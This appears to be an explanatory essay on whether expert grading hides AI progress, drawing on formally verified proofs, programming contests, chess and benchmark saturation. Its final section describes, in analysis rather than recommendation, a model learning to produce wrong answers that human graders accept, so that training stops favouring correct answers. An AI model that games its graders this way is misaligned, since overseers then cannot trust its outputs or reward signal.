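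OpenAI's manuscripts provide some possible examples of false rejection. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination".

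The mathematicians objected to the writing, and a clearer version of the same proof might have satisfied them, so this is not yet a case of ability beyond an expert's grasp. A correct result still earns no credit if it is rejected, whatever the reason. But these were false rejections only if the mathematics is right. If a manuscript includes a formal proof, a computer can check it, however badly the paper is written.

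## What does mathematics show, where a computer can check the proof?

To have a computer check a proof, a mathematician writes the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument in a formal language such as Lean. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from a few axioms or something already proved. Mathematicians can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet, so *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, an online collection of formal statements, requires a proof with no "sorry" and no axioms beyond the three standard ones. Barring a bug in Lean, a file that passes shows that the statement follows from the axioms, even if nobody understands the argument. Checking whether the steps are correct has no grader ceiling, because Lean applies the same check to a student's exercise as to a proof that no living mathematician could have found.

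People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. A statement can be true just because nothing fits its description. For example, "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such numbers. The online collection had the same fault in its version of the Hodge conjecture, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The conjecture concerns certain geometric shapes, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard showed that the collection's definitions left all of these shapes without any points. Lean would have accepted a proof of the formal statement that had nothing to do with the conjecture.

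A review in September 2026 found more faults. An error in the statement of P versus NP put every yes-or-no problem into NP. A two-dimensional toy model satisfied the existence part of the Yang–Mills statement, which is supposed to describe a four-dimensional theory. People found these errors by reading definitions, which is usually far less work than reading a proof but requires expertise, and even experts can miss errors.

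Formal proofs of new results used to be rare because they took so long to write. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn estimates that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks, even when the computer already has all the concepts. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked formalization specialists to check one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. They confirmed it after half a year.

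### From contest problems to unsolved ones

In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. It worked under contest conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score, ZME Science's *An AI Just Took Gold at the World’s Hardest Math Contest* reports. OpenAI published its result before any official check. Google, which also reached gold that year, had the organizers validate its score, according to Mediafax's *Google şi OpenAI câştigă aurul la Olimpiada Internaţională de Matematică*.

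Publicly available models scored far lower. The testing platform MathArena gave them the same six problems, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 13 points, six short of a bronze medal. Anyone who judged AI by public models that week would have underestimated the best AI score by 22 points.

A year later AI systems had full marks, so the contest can't measure any further progress at the top.

FrontierMath's Tier 4, the research-level part of Epoch AI's benchmark, took only a little longer to saturate. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025 and 48% in May 2026. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

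The last part of that curve is too steep because Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in the benchmark in June. Even a perfect solver would have scored only about 62% on the old version, so a score of 48% on it corresponds to about 77% on the corrected version. Of the 50 points gained between May and September, roughly 29 would then come from repairing the benchmark and 20 from better models. A forecaster who asked in May when a model would score 90% on the old version was asking about a score that a model could hardly reach without luck or leaked answers.

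Unsolved problems leave more room to measure progress than Tier 4, which GPT-6 Astra had almost finished. Epoch AI also has a set of 68 open Erdős problems, and the same model solved two of them within the fixed budget. No human has solved any of these problems, so no human score caps the result, but the measure is coarse. With two successes in 68 attempts, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. Nobody knows how hard the other 66 problems are, so solving ten of them next year might mean that AI had improved greatly or that those ten were easy. The result also depends on the budget, and AI companies have spent far more on single problems.

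### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether smooth motion in three dimensions can lead to a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. Proving any one of four statements solves the official prize problem. Statements A and B assert that a fluid with no outside force acting on it always keeps moving smoothly. Statements C and D assert that the motion can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. A and C are about unbounded space, while B and D are about a space that repeats at regular intervals.

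OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an unreleased model had proved C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and then forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks. Its speed grows without limit while the total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous, and the hard part is making them cancel exactly enough that the outside force stays smooth.

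The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a breakdown under an outside force meets the terms of the prize, and read OpenAI's decision not to claim it as a sign of doubt. The first worry looks mistaken, because C explicitly allows a smooth force. But proving C doesn't refute A, since a fluid with no outside force might still move smoothly forever. OpenAI's agents did find a breakdown without any force for the Euler equations, which simplify Navier-Stokes by ignoring friction within the fluid.

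About 10,000 AI agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof, 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices. People at OpenAI steered the search. They started it after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, moved agents over from other problems after the Euler result, and passed the most useful findings between groups of agents.

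The agents also had human work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to stack infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that their combination breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed wasn't smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic then used AI models to get a smooth force for Euler, and had a proof checked in Lean by 22 August 2026. Mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next prize problem solved.

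The best researchers, with AI help, seem to have been close to the result already. The proof is strong evidence that the model is fast, and weaker evidence that it can do mathematics far beyond the experts' abilities.

Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI or its agents knew more about his approach than the company has admitted. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, but denied that anyone had fed their work to the model. OpenAI cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Lean can't settle this dispute, because it doesn't check where an idea came from. The same problem came up with an earlier OpenAI result, when a mathematician told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces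 AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model had failed to credit very similar ideas in the literature.

### A checked proof that experts struggle to read

OpenAI's paper is 166 pages long. At one week of work per page, one person would need more than three years to formalize it, but GPT-6 Astra produced and checked the Lean version in 17 hours. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians broadly agreed that the result was correct. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that this agreement rested on the Lean code, which had compiled as expected.

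Experts who read the paper did not get much from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano complained that it did not mark which parts were important and which were routine, and thought it could help the field only after serious rewriting. Acceptance of the proof would have taken much longer if it had depended on experts reading the paper.

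On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* calls the mismatch unlikely to be fatal. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

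If Hansen is right, an error in the paper would not affect the theorem, because Lean has checked a separate argument for it. But mathematicians who study the paper can't assume that its steps are sound. The mismatch also took a month to find, which suggests that few people had closely compared the paper with the Lean proof.

The theorem still holds. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and the online collection of formal statements still listed the problem as open when its maintainers revised it in September.

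### Does Yang–Mills theory exist?

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe every fundamental force except gravity, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. Mathematicians want a construction of the theory that makes no approximations. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, by Jaffe and Witten, sets out the official problem in two parts. The first is to show that a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four-dimensional space-time and satisfies standard axioms. The second is to show that it has a mass gap, meaning that every state except the vacuum has an energy of at least some fixed Δ > 0. A mass gap would help explain why the force that holds atomic nuclei together acts only over short distances.

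Even the first part was well beyond what anyone had formalized. In March, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (*Formalization of QFT*, 2026) used Lean to check the construction of a free field in four dimensions, a theory in which particles never interact. They presented it as a proof of concept for formalizing long arguments in mathematical physics.

OpenAI says its models produced a written proof of Yang–Mills existence on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. It announced the result on 26 October, but left the release of the proof to a committee of five physicists it had convened, led by David Gross. The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. According to Mint, the physicists had checked that the roughly million-line Lean formalization corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

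So five experts reasonably accepted a proof they could not entirely follow, because Lean had checked the steps and they had checked the statement being proved. The weak point is therefore the statement, which Peter Woit of Columbia University attacked in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026).

Woit objects to how the proof gets from approximations to the real theory. Mathematicians usually start with a simplified version of a theory, for instance on a finite grid, and show that finer grids and larger regions lead to a limit. A compactness argument shows only that some selection of the approximations has a limit. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... stays between 0 and 1, and keeping every second term gives a limit of either 0 or 1, depending on where you start. Similarly, a compactness argument can show that a limiting theory exists without showing that it is unique or has the right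 physical properties.

The official problem text rules out this "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is the kind the text excludes and that it establishes nothing comparable to the mass gap. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* also reports that the paper proves neither a mass gap nor a unique limit as the volume becomes infinite.

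The committee, which OpenAI chose, disagrees with Woit about whether the result counts as a solution to the first part of the problem, Yang–Mills existence. One member, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the problem text with Edward Witten, who called the result a "very important milestone". Neither Jaffe's membership nor Witten's praise settles what the text requires. But Woit doesn't claim that Lean accepted a false step, so the proof probably establishes something new whichever side is right.

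Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee released the 1,147 pages and further assessments after complaints about the secrecy. The manuscript also covers quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks and gluons) and a model that OpenAI had described as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. Woit calls the assessments of both parts highly incomplete. He considers OpenAI's description fraudulent because the model has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass.

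Nobody has proved the mass gap. Witten told Mint he guesses a proof is "pretty far off", because there is no earlier work to build on like there was for the existence proof. For that proof, OpenAI's model had techniques to draw on that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the existence proof took a great deal of difficult work but no leap beyond human mathematics.

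### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On the same day as the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI also claimed to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, faster methods may exist, but any method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero.

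A method that took 2^√n steps would refute it. For 400 variables, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 121 digits, while 2^√400 is only about a million. These figures are illustrative and are not OpenAI's own bound. Such a method would still not prove that P = NP, because 2^√n eventually grows faster than any fixed power of n.

OpenAI's algorithm counts exactly how many choices of values work, which is more than the refutation requires, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean verified it the next day. As with Navier–Stokes, the Lean version differs from the paper. It proves a slightly weaker bound that is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz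 vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

Anthropic also claims to have refuted the hypothesis and has published its own Lean proof. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, citing WIRED, reports that researchers have not yet independently verified either result. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are organizing a review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They have warned that their involvement does not certify the proof.

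The claim looks likely to hold up. Two companies have Lean proofs. Textbooks define 3-SAT and running time precisely, so the reviewers have much less room to disagree about the statement than the Yang–Mills committee did. But the faulty definition of NP in the online collection shows that people can make mistakes in formalizing these concepts too.

If the result does hold up, most computer scientists were wrong to believe the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers relied on it. An expert-written answer key that listed the hypothesis as true would have marked a model's correct answer wrong. A grader who shared Williams's longtime scepticism of the hypothesis would have given the model credit. Williams told reporters that he felt vindicated, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

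### Sixty-two days

The dates of these results give a rare direct measure of how far recognition lags behind ability.

| Result | Written proof | Lean check finished | Announced | Outside acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 5 September | 6 September | 8 September | Broad agreement by 22 September |
| Yang–Mills existence | 9 September | 16 October | 26 October | Committee satisfied on 10 November; others dispute what it proves |
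| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 16 October | 17 October | 26 October | Review under way |

For Yang–Mills, 62 days passed between the written proof and the committee's acceptance. The Lean version took the first 37 days, the announcement came 10 days later, and the committee finished 15 days after that.

OpenAI's choices caused some of this delay. The Yang–Mills formalization was ready on 16 October and the hypothesis result a day later, but OpenAI announced both on the 26th, so the ten-day wait looks like scheduling. The company was also trying out different ways to publish. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI released a third result, in mathematics, directly to the public. It gave the computer science result to outside experts to explain while publishing the AI's output, and let the physicists decide when to release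 theirs. OpenAI's mathematical advisers had advised against giving selected people early access.

Excluding the ten days, checking took up to 52 days. That figure partly reflects OpenAI's decision to withhold the proof, so it doesn't cleanly measure how long experts need to recognize a result. OpenAI says it waited until the Lean version was complete because the work was so long and complex. If it had published the 1,147 pages on 9 September, other groups might have ignored them, as people do with most thousand-page proofs by strangers. Or they could have started formalizing the proof then, and might have finished sooner or later than OpenAI did.

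A fixed delay of 62 days would make a trend-based forecast only two months late, because it shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. A growing delay is worse because it makes the slope look flatter. If the delay grew from nothing to 62 days over one year, that year's progress would take 427 days to become visible and would look 15% slower than it was. A forecaster who extended that slope to a milestone five years away would place it about a year too late.

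Three results from two months can't show such a trend. The delay seems to depend more on how long and complicated the proof is than on when the model found it, since the newest of the three was checked in Lean within a day. AI models are also making formalization faster, so the same progress that produces unreadable proofs helps to check them.

Mathematics gives the hidden-progress argument some real support. AI systems produced important results before experts could follow them, and people who judged only by reading the papers would have recognized the results much later, if at all. But the delay lasted only weeks because a computer could check the steps. It would be hard to blame graders for a forecast that is several years late in a field where computers routinely check proofs.

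Computer checking is not yet routine. Companies choose which proofs to formalize and publish, and the three results above got exceptional attention because they addressed some of the most famous problems available. More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts had no Lean proof. Some of those may be correct and still wait years for someone to read them.

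## What do competitive programming and chess show, where scores can pass human level?

Programming contests and chess games produce scores that measure how much better one AI system is than another, whereas a proof checker only confirms that a result is right. No expert has to judge the answers, and some of these scores can rise well past those of the best humans. We can therefore test whether graders hide progress by comparing how fast AI systems improved on these scores before and after they reached human level. If the pace stayed the same, graders are the more likely reason that expert-graded scores flatten at human level. If the pace dropped here too, progress may simply have slowed.

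In programming contests, AI systems went from average contestants to winners in two years.

| Contest | AI system | AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informatics Olympiad 2024 | OpenAI | 213 of 600 points | Gold medals from about 360 |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | OpenAI | 2nd place | Winner's score 9.5% higher |
| Informatics Olympiad 2025 | OpenAI | 6th place | 330 contestants |
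| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | Best team solved 11 |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | OpenAI | 1st place | 12 finalists |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points, 5 of 5 problems | Best finalist had 4,300 |
| Informatics Olympiad 2026 | NVIDIA (unofficial) | 535.4 of 600 points | Best contestant had 498.27 |

### Contests with a top mark

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students shared one computer and had five hours to solve 12 problems. A team solved a problem only if its program passed every hidden test. St. Petersburg State University won with 11, according to ICPC's final scoreboard (2025). OpenAI's system solved all 12 under the same five-hour limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).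 In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said that the system's first answer was right on 11 problems and that it needed nine submissions for the hardest.

A system that solves every problem can't score higher next year, however much it improves, but its solving time may still be informative. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems in a combined 677 minutes, according to Google DeepMind (2025), while the University of Tokyo's team needed 1,116 minutes to solve ten. But a company can shorten the time by using more computers, so a faster solution doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

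The International Olympiad in Informatics is for high-school students, so its winner is not necessarily among the world's best programmers. It has six problems worth 100 points each and gives partial credit. OpenAI's 2024 system placed in the 49th percentile. A year later, its successor finished ahead of all but five human contestants under the same time limit and cap of 50 submissions per problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025).

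In August 2026 an NVIDIA team ran its own system on the informatics Olympiad's problems during the contest, before the problems were public. The system scored 535.4, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). The overall champion, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). The organizers did not supervise NVIDIA's run. When the team later ran a simpler version of the system five times, the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so its lead over Xu was not completely secure.

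The lead may also have been useful as a measure only briefly. By 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100% on the Olympiad problems in Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), an outside test. Models may have seen some of these problems in training if they come from past Olympiads. Gemini used more than eight times as many tokens (pieces of text) per test as Astra but cost less, $5.31 against $6.50. Once two models have full marks, ranking them means deciding whether tokens, cost or time matters most.

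Harder problems can make a contest useful again after AI systems can solve the existing ones. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites 12 of the world's best programmers to its annual finals. OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter the algorithm division in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In 2026 OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved.

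The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved three of the five problems quickly but took about three hours on the fourth and longer on the fifth. In earlier contests, it had typically solved everything in under an hour. The problem setters had therefore found problems that were still hard for the system, even though no human finalist could solve some of them.

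### Ratings against human players

The website Codeforces holds regular contests and gives each contestant an Elo-style rating. AI companies estimate the rating their models would earn there. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) describes one method. Codeforces rates each problem's difficulty on the same scale as its contestants, so researchers can record which problems a model solves and find the rating that best fits those results.

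If the hardest available problems are rated 3,500, a model rated 3,900 should solve 91% of them, and one rated 4,300 should solve 99%. With 50 such problems, the expected difference is four problems. A model that solves all 50 could have any rating above about 3,900, so the estimate depends largely on which ratings the researchers assumed were plausible beforehand.

The other common method uses the model's place in a contest. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, look for the rating r that satisfies

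m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

where m is the model's place and the sum runs over the ratings rᵢ of the human contestants. This method has a hard limit, because nobody can place higher than first. In a contest with 1,000 contestants who all have a rating of 1,500, the winner gets about 2,700, whether the victory was narrow or overwhelming. Against 12 contestants rated 3,500, the limit is about 3,900.

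OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives GPT-4o a Codeforces rating of 808, better than 11% of contestants. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, reached 1,258, o1 reached 1,673, and an early version of o3 reached 2,724, better than 99.8%. In February 2026 Google claimed 3,455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to the Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026). DeepSeek claims 3,206 for V4 Pro in its model card, which lists GPT-5.4 at 3,168. According to ForkLog, DeepSeek says V4 Pro's rating would rank 23rd among active programmers. The five highest-rated humans on Codeforces have had ratings between about 3,500 and 3,800, so none of the models' claimed ratings is higher than the best human's.

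The claims are also hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues point out that DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for its R1 model and later gave 1,530 for the same version. They tested five other models on 2025 Codeforces contests to see what could cause such differences. A contestant loses points for wrong submissions before a correct one, so a model that tries several solutions gets a better rating if the researchers treat the correct one as its first submission. Changing the order of submissions changed one model's rating in one contest by 394 points. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 2,070 in the second-hardest division of contests and 948 in the easiest. When the researchers ran MiniMax-M2 three times on the same eight contests, its average rating varied by 349 points.

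Some effects in the study were smaller. With nine attempts per problem, the order of submissions changed DeepSeek v3.1's rating by only 70 points on average, and Kimi K2's average hardly varied between runs. Zheng and colleagues used test cases written mostly by an AI model because Codeforces keeps its own tests secret. They didn't test any of the models with claimed ratings above 3,000, and those claims still need an independent check.

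Companies also use very different amounts of computing per answer. OpenAI rated its 2024 Olympiad model at 1,807 with ordinary sampling, and the same model at 2,214 with a procedure that generated many solutions and selected the most promising. At the Olympiad itself, allowing 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50 would have raised its score from 213 points to 362, just enough for gold.

NVIDIA's result also depended on computing power. In each of five rounds, its general system generated up to 200 solutions per problem, submitted ten, and used the scores to improve the next batch. On the 2025 Olympiad, the system averaged 304 points with one solution per problem and scored 502 with the full procedure. The cutoff for a gold medal was 438.3. For the live run in 2026, the team used up to 760 specialized processors, and Ficek and colleagues accept that the system and the human contestants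 did not have equal resources.

### Scores with no known best

In AtCoder's heuristic division, contestants work on a single problem with no known best solution, such as planning production in a factory. A program scores each solution, so scores aren't capped at human level, and a contestant gets credit for an improvement even if nobody understands how it works.

In December 2025, an AI agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 human participants in a four-hour AtCoder contest. The agent found a search method that the problem's author had not anticipated. He had expected the problem to be difficult for language models and was stunned by the result. If he had graded the entries by how closely they followed his intended solution, he might have marked the winner down. The agent made nearly 4,800 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, at a total cost of about $1,300. Despite this win, its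 rating across all its contests would have placed it only 66th.

The best human optimizers still beat OpenAI in July 2025. Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the ten-hour final with about 1.81 trillion points to OpenAI's 1.65 trillion, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. OpenAI had led for most of the contest.

In 2026 the organizers picked a problem meant to favour humans and spread the contest over two days. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the final ranking uses new inputs, which guards against programs tuned to the visible tests. OpenAI won easily. Psyho told Understanding AI that humans would probably have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was a guess. OpenAI sponsored the event, though it had also sponsored the one it lost.

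Optimization scores are hard to use for a forecast because nobody knows how much progress a point represents. If the best possible score in 2025 was 1.85 trillion, Psyho fell short of it by 38 billion and OpenAI's model by 195 billion, about five times as much. If it was 10 trillion, both were far from it and almost level. Scores must also level off as solutions approach the best possible one, and from the outside this looks the same as a slowdown in AI progress. Each final uses a new problem with its own scoring, so progress can't be measured by subtracting a 9.5% deficit one year from a lead the next. Psyho's estimate in days of human work is vague, but it has the same meaning from one problem to another.

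Epoch AI recommends optimization tasks for this kind of measurement because a benchmark can keep using them after AI passes the human baseline. One of its examples, PostTrainBench, measures how well AI systems can train other models. Unlike the AtCoder finals, such a benchmark could show whether the pace of progress changed at human level, if researchers kept the same tasks and computing budget for several years.

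### Did progress slow at human level?

Among the coding scores, only the Codeforces ratings cover enough time to estimate a rate of improvement. The claimed ratings rose by 1,916 points, or about 270 a month, from OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to its o3, announced that December. They rose by another 731 points, or about 50 a month, in the 14 months between o3 and Gemini 3 Deep Think.

At face value, this is a large slowdown near the level of the best humans, on a scale where programs do the grading. It would support the view that expert-graded scores flatten because progress slows. Even if o3's rating was 500 points too high and Deep Think's was 500 too low, the pace would still have dropped from about 200 points a month to about 125.

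But the slowdown depends on starting with GPT-4o, a general model from before companies trained models to reason at length. Google's AlphaCode 2, a specialized system from December 2023, had already done better than 85% of Codeforces contestants, which corresponds to a rating of roughly 1,600 on OpenAI's scale. o3's rating was about 1,100 points higher a year later, a gain of a little over 90 a month. The later pace of 50 a month is still slower than that, but if o3's rating was 500 points too high, progress sped up instead. AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million solutions per problem, so computing budgets complicate this comparison too.

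Both calculations also end below the best humans. Almost the only evidence on the pace beyond that level is a remark by OpenAI's Borys Minaiev during the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final. He said that six months earlier, OpenAI couldn't have solved most of the problems. If "couldn't have solved most" means a 40% chance on each problem then and a 90% chance now, the gain is about 450 Elo points, or 75 a month. This would be faster than the 50 a month between o3 and Deep Think. The estimate is only illustrative, because the percentages are guesses, Minaiev works for OpenAI, and the system used extra computing during the contest.

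In contest programming, AI systems passed the best contestants and kept a clear lead, so progress did not stop at human level, but the results don't show whether it continued at the same pace. In the cleanest available comparison, Ficek and colleagues tested models on single attempts at the 2025 Olympiad problems under identical conditions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, earned 40.7% of the points, and GLM-5.2, from 2026, earned 66.0%. But a gold medal required 73%, so both models were still below the top students, and the newer one could have seen the problems in training.

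### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess programs' ratings stay precise above human level because the programs can play one another, and one that beats every grandmaster can still lose to a better program. Coding ratings could work the same way if companies regularly entered their models in contests against each other.

Manheim concludes from such ratings that programs became far better than the best grandmasters only around a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He gives no figures, but matches between champions and programs fit his claim.

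| Year | Match | Result | Program's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue v. Kasparov | 3½–2½ | 58 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz v. Kramnik | 4–4 | 0 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior v. Kasparov | 3–3 | 0 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz v. Kramnik | 4–2 | 120 |

The last column uses the Elo formula to convert each result into a rating lead. If these leads were accurate, programs gained only about 60 Elo points on the champions in the nine years after they first matched them, even though no human was grading their moves. A forecaster who saw only this table might conclude that chess programs had nearly stopped improving once they reached human level.

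Short matches can't support that conclusion, since luck can easily shift the result of a six-game match by 100 Elo points either way. The computers also changed, from a supercomputer that IBM built for chess (Deep Blue) to a PC running a commercial program (Deep Fritz in 2006). Software that does slightly better on a far cheaper machine has improved a great deal. Progress over those years therefore looks stagnant if one tracks the strongest system of the day, but rapid if one holds the computer fixed. Rating lists for programs have a similar weakness, because a new entry may combine better software with a faster machine. Testing the pace properly would require ratings for old and new programs on the same hardware, plus enough games against humans to show where human level lies on that scale.

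If grandmasters had graded moves over those years, the scores they gave might not have levelled off either. Suppose a grandmaster finds the best move in 85 of 100 positions and gives a program one mark each time it matches his choice. An equally accurate program that makes its mistakes in different positions would score about 72, and a perfect program would score 85. Scores would therefore keep rising after the program overtook him, but only by 13 marks, even if it reached perfect play. With only 100 positions, chance could move a program's score by four marks either way, so he would need many more positions to detect the later improvements. If the program shared his misconceptions, its score could even fall as it improved, as with a faulty answer key.

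A grandmaster's judgement also affected the 1997 match. Kasparov, the world's best player, misjudged his position in the second game and resigned when, as analysts soon concluded, he could have drawn, which gave Deep Blue the game. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

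## Can the findings from mathematics and code be carried over to other fields?

Proof checkers and test programs can reveal progress that human graders would miss, but AI companies also use these programs to train their models. AI may therefore have improved faster in mathematics and programming than in fields without automatic checks. If so, anyone who assumes that AI has made equally large but unseen gains in law or medicine will overestimate its progress in those fields.

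The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes a general rule: the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He expects AI to solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check. The ideal task has five properties:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- A checker can handle many solutions at once.
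- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

A sudoku has at least the first four. A diet has almost none of them, because anyone can invent one quickly but it takes years to find out whether it is good for people. Wei also notes that preparation, such as writing an answer key or thorough tests, can make a task easier to check.

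### Training on checked answers

To train a model this way, a company starts with problems whose answers a program can check. The model might write eight solutions to one problem, and the program marks each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two are right, the average mark is 0.25, so the right solutions are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. Training then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. No person has to read the solutions, so the company can repeat the process millions of times.

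Human graders can give the marks instead, but their mistakes weaken the training. On average, a right answer earns 1 minus the false rejection rate and a wrong answer earns the false acceptance rate, so the advantage of being right is

1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate

A grader who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones gives right answers an advantage of 0.6. If the model learns to write wrong answers that she also accepts 90% of the time, the advantage falls to zero and training no longer favours right answers.

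A grader who can't recognize better answers can't reward them in training, which is a problem for the claim that graders hide a lot of progress outside mathematics and code. In a field that relies on such graders, any ability beyond theirs would have to come from a source other than their grading, such as larger models or skills learned on checkable tasks.

Wei's evidence for his rule is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to check. But he also observes that a benchmark that is slow or unreliable to grade would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly build benchmarks for checkable tasks, nearly all solved benchmarks will be checkable, even if AI has improved just as much at everything else. Wei may well be right to expect a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to check, but the list of solved benchmarks doesn't show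 this.

Some skills may carry over. A model that learns in mathematics to test its own steps and abandon a bad approach might do the same when it weighs evidence about an election. It might instead learn tricks that work only on problems with a single right answer.

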